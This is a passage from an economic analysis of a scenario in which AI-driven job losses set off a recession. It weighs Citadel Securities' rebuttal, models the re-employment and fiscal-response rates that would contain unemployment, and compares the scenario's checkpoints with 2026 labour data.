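### Citadel Securities' reply

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied within days, arguing that AI's ability to improve itself does not make companies adopt it ever faster. New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, because reorganising work is expensive and the last adopters gain least. The firm also cited survey data in which the share of people using AI daily for work was fairly stable.

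However, an S-curve does not rule out the scenario. Suppose AI eventually eliminates 12 percent of jobs, and the number eliminated initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100 percent a year. In the steepest 28 months of that curve, about 6 percent of all jobs would disappear. If none of the displaced workers found new jobs, unemployment would rise from 4.3 percent to more than 10 percent. The outcome depends on the curve's height and steepness, which Citadel Securities does not estimate.

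The firm's second brake is the cost of computing. If companies automate quickly, demand for computing power pushes up its price, and they stop replacing workers once AI costs more than people do. How soon this happens depends on which of Citrini Research's figures a modeller uses. In one passage, an AI agent does the product manager's work for $200 a month, a seventy-fifth of her salary, so the price could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. In another, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. If AI prices doubled, that company's savings would disappear.

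GeekWire answers that better algorithms, better hardware and price competition are lowering computing costs. If demand doubled the price of computing power while efficiency gains halved the amount needed every year, the higher price would act as a brake for only about a year. A model should include both rising demand and improving efficiency, but the memo includes only efficiency.

Citadel Securities also reported that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year. This was good evidence that the collapse had not begun by February 2026. But white-collar job openings in the scenario do not collapse until late 2026, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen after February.

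Both firms have commercial interests in the subject. Fortune (2026) describes Citrini Research's founder, James van Geelen, as the top finance writer on Substack and reports his claim that his portfolio has gained more than 200 percent since May 2023. A frightening scenario can attract readers and move the prices of the shares he covers. Citadel Securities makes money from trading, and its reply carries a disclaimer that the note is for professional clients and is not investment research.

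### Where the saved money goes

Citrini Research writes that every dollar saved on staff went into AI, but in its own example, a company that cuts wages by $30 million spends only $15 million more on AI. The other $15 million has to become lower prices, higher profits or other spending, and the memo does not cover where it goes.

The scenario also counts falling prices as a loss to sellers but not as a gain to buyers. For example, its AI agents push the commission of a home buyer's estate agent from as much as 3 percent to under 1 percent. On a $500,000 house, that saves at least $10,000, which somebody can spend on something else. Barro's *Good Things Are Good* makes the same point about companies that pay less for software and so have more money to hire and expand. Krugman expects cheaper goods to raise the real incomes of people whose jobs are safe, so that they spend more as displaced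 workers spend less.

The strength of this price feedback depends on competition. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) models a single firm with no competitors. Once AI becomes productive enough, the firm replaces its workers, and its profits rise while its output falls. Most economic models of automation assume perfect competition. According to the paper, real markets fall between the two, so a modeller should run the scenario under both assumptions.

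The largest sum the memo leaves out is the income that moves from workers to owners of capital. Labour's share of output falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that owners spend part of this money and save the rest, which pays for investment such as data centres. This is true, but data centres could absorb only a little of the money. Citadel Securities puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2 percent of output, so the 10 percent of output that moves to owners is more than $3 trillion a year. The big cloud companies in the scenario invest at most $800 billion a year, only $150 billion more than the 2026 figure. The rest would have to return through other investment, owners' consumption or sales abroad.

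Citadel Securities adds that output cannot boom while total spending collapses, because the national accounts record every sale as someone's spending. This is a sound objection to what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy, but it does not rule out the recession that follows in 2027, when output falls too. The firm also argues that a lasting collapse in demand would require near-total replacement of human labour and no fiscal response. A two-year slump needs much less, as US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 without mass automation.

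Krugman accepts one way that AI could cause a recession. If the people and companies that lose from AI carry heavy debts, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for this, but Citrini Research bases half of its memo on software loans and mortgages. This disagreement matters more than the one about jobs, because data on who owes what could settle much of it.

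Automation can also shrink output in a consistent model. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a case in which most people cannot afford what companies produce and the owners already have all they want, so companies cut production and investment. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) considers such a shortage of demand unlikely, because lower prices make people's existing wealth go further and the Federal Reserve can still encourage investment. The scenario therefore needs an assumption about how rich people use additional income, which the memo does not provide.

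### How quickly displaced workers would need new jobs

A simple equation gives a break-even rate for re-employment. Let x be the number of percentage points by which unemployment exceeds its early 2026 level of 4.3 percent:

x′ = a + bx − hx

Here a is the number of points a year that AI adds directly to x, and b is the strength of the loop, measured as the further job losses that lower spending causes each year for every displaced worker. The rate at which displaced workers find jobs that restore their old income is h. In the scenario, x rises from 0 to 5.9 in about 28 months. The table shows four combinations of a and b that produce this rise when h is zero. For each combination, it also shows how quickly half of the displaced workers would have to find comparable jobs to keep unemployment below 10.2 percent permanently.

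| Direct job losses, points per year | Strength of the loop, per year | Half must find comparable jobs within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| 1 | 0.70 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.19 | 16 months |
| 2.5 | None | 19 months |

The last row reaches 10.2 percent without a feedback loop, so the memo's most quoted number is not evidence of a spiral. A model in which AI eliminates 2.5 percent of jobs a year and no displaced worker finds another would give the same result.

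The scenario's figures for October 2026 help narrow the range. There are just under 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people for each, which implies an unemployment rate of about 5.6 percent. A rise of 1.3 percentage points in eight months, followed by the later rise to 10.2 percent, fits direct losses of about 1.75 points a year and a loop strength of 0.3. The loop would then account for less than a third of the extra unemployment, and half of the displaced workers would have to find comparable jobs within 14 months. These values are rough because the memo's figures are rounded, but they suggest that the supposed spiral adds less to unemployment than the layoffs themselves.

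Citrini Research's strongest argument is that re-employment could fail this time, because AI is also improving at the jobs people would move to. It concedes that for two centuries new technology has created more jobs than it destroyed. In the equation, its argument means that h falls as AI advances. With direct losses of 1 point a year and a loop strength of 0.7, unemployment would level off at 5.8 percent if half the displaced workers found comparable jobs within six months. If competition for the remaining jobs doubled that time to a year, unemployment would keep rising by about a point a year.

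In a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) explicitly model how displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations. With modest AI progress, unemployment is only 0.1 percentage points higher by 2030. In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 percent a year. Rapid displacement therefore accompanies a boom in their model and a recession in Citrini Research's. Anthropic has an interest in the answer too, but its researchers have at least written down equations that others can change.

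### How quickly governments would need to act

The scenario's economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and a year later the government has passed neither of two proposed laws to share AI's gains with households. That response is slower than in the last two American crises. After a recession began in December 2007, President Bush signed a first package of tax rebates two months later, and President Obama signed a much larger stimulus 14 months into the recession. In 2020, President Trump signed the CARES Act two weeks after declaring a national emergency, and payments reached households in April.

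The same equation can include these lags. Suppose government support replaces either all or half of the spending that displaced workers have cut, which weakens the loop by the same proportion. Suppose also that nobody finds a new job, and that time zero is the start of the layoffs.

| Response | Unemployment in June 2028, strong loop (a = 1, b = 0.7) | Unemployment in June 2028, weak loop (a = 1.75, b = 0.3) |
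|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| All lost spending, after 2 months | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| All lost spending, after 14 months | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Half of lost spending, after 2 months | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Half of lost spending, after 14 months | 8.5% | 9.4% |

The size of the response matters more than its speed in this scenario. Full support after 14 months does better than half that support after two months. This fits what happened after 2007, when Congress acted within two months but unemployment still rose to 10 percent.

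Support for spending also achieves much less if the loop is weak, because it does not bring back the jobs that AI eliminates directly. Governments would then have to help people into new work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends better data collection and trials of applied training and wage insurance, which typically covers part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. This insurance would reduce the product manager's lost income even though she is working again. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the economist Raghuram Rajan warns that there are no easy public responses to unemployment that is widespread but not universal.

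The necessary borrowing would be large but not unprecedented. Suppose that for each dollar of income that moves from workers to owners, workers would have spent 90 cents and owners spend or invest 60 cents. Moving 10 percent of output would then reduce demand by 3 percent of output. Federal receipts, which normally equal about 17 percent of output, are also 12 percent below forecast in the scenario, a shortfall of about another 2 percent of output. Filling both gaps would take extra borrowing of 5 percent of output a year. Citrini Research notes that the government accepted deficits of 15 percent of output during the pandemic, but argues that everyone expected those to be temporary. That is a good reason to doubt that Congress would borrow as freely for a decade, but a weaker reason to expect it to do nothing for the first year.

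Central banks could also respond late. Aberdeen Investments, an asset manager, has added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its forecasts. In it, central banks hesitate before cutting interest rates, perhaps because they mistake rising unemployment for a permanent feature of the economy that lower rates cannot cure. A delayed response is a more plausible assumption than one that never works, and modellers can vary the length of the delay.

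### The scenario and the data so far

The US labour market is already weak when the scenario's crisis begins. *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen* (McNerney, 2026) reports that the economy added 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024. It lost 92,000 jobs in February 2026 and gained 178,000 in March (Dollars & Sense, *Unemployment as Policy*, 2026), so a single month's figure shows very little.

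The table compares the scenario's checkpoints with published figures. The 6.8 million openings are Dollars & Sense's count of 17.7 million people who wanted work divided by its figure of 2.6 such people per opening. The productivity figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate cited earlier.

| Measure | Scenario | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | About 5.6% in October 2026 | 4.3% in March 2026 |
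| Job openings | Under 5.5 million in October 2026 | About 6.8 million in March 2026 |
| Officially unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 in October 2026 | About 1.1 in March 2026 |
| Growth in output per hour | Fastest since the 1950s | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

The labour-market figures predate the checkpoints by seven months, so they describe the starting point rather than test the forecast. Productivity is a fairer test. Under the scenario, output per hour should have been growing by late 2026 at a rate unseen for decades, but it was not. The first link in the loop, in which AI lets companies produce much more with fewer people, was therefore either weaker than the scenario requires or not yet visible in the national figures.

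Labour's share of output fell 8 points between 1974 and 2024, and it would have to fall about 16 times as fast in this scenario. If it fell steadily from 56 to 46 percent, it would be about 51 percent at the end of 2026. Anyone checking this has to use the same measure throughout, because a share that counts only employees' pay is lower than one that also counts the labour of self-employed people. A falling share would not show that AI was the cause, since profits can rise for many reasons.

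Finding the cause of job losses is just as difficult. Four days after the memo appeared, the payments company Block announced large layoffs, and Citrini Research's co-author Alap Shah called them a "textbook example" of its argument. AI Central's *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?* counters with monthly tracking by Yale's Budget Lab, which had found no disruption across the whole labour market by early March. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had stayed flat since late 2022. At the end of June, the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) still found no collapse caused by AI, but it did find a crisis in youth unemployment. The institute had earlier found that summer hiring of teenagers had slowed in the sectors that AI affects least, which suggests that something other than AI was holding back employment.

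Household data give another early check. Noel (2026), in *Micro-Level Evidence of a K-Shaped Economy*, found no sign of growing inequality in households' cash reserves and found that spending was growing at similar rates across groups. But if high earners who lose their jobs can live on savings for two or three quarters, their spending would look normal for most of the first year of a real crisis and fall only months after the layoffs.

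None of these figures can rule out a crisis in 2028. With direct losses of 1 point a year and a loop strength of 0.7, unemployment would be only 1.1 points higher after ten months, which an ordinary slowdown could also cause. A missed checkpoint is evidence against the memo's timetable but not against its loop, which could start two years later. To test the loop, researchers would have to follow people who lose their jobs to AI and record what they earn a year later. They would also need to compare local spending in cities with many such layoffs and cities with few, and find out whether companies that save money with AI lower their prices, hire elsewhere or keep the savings as profit.
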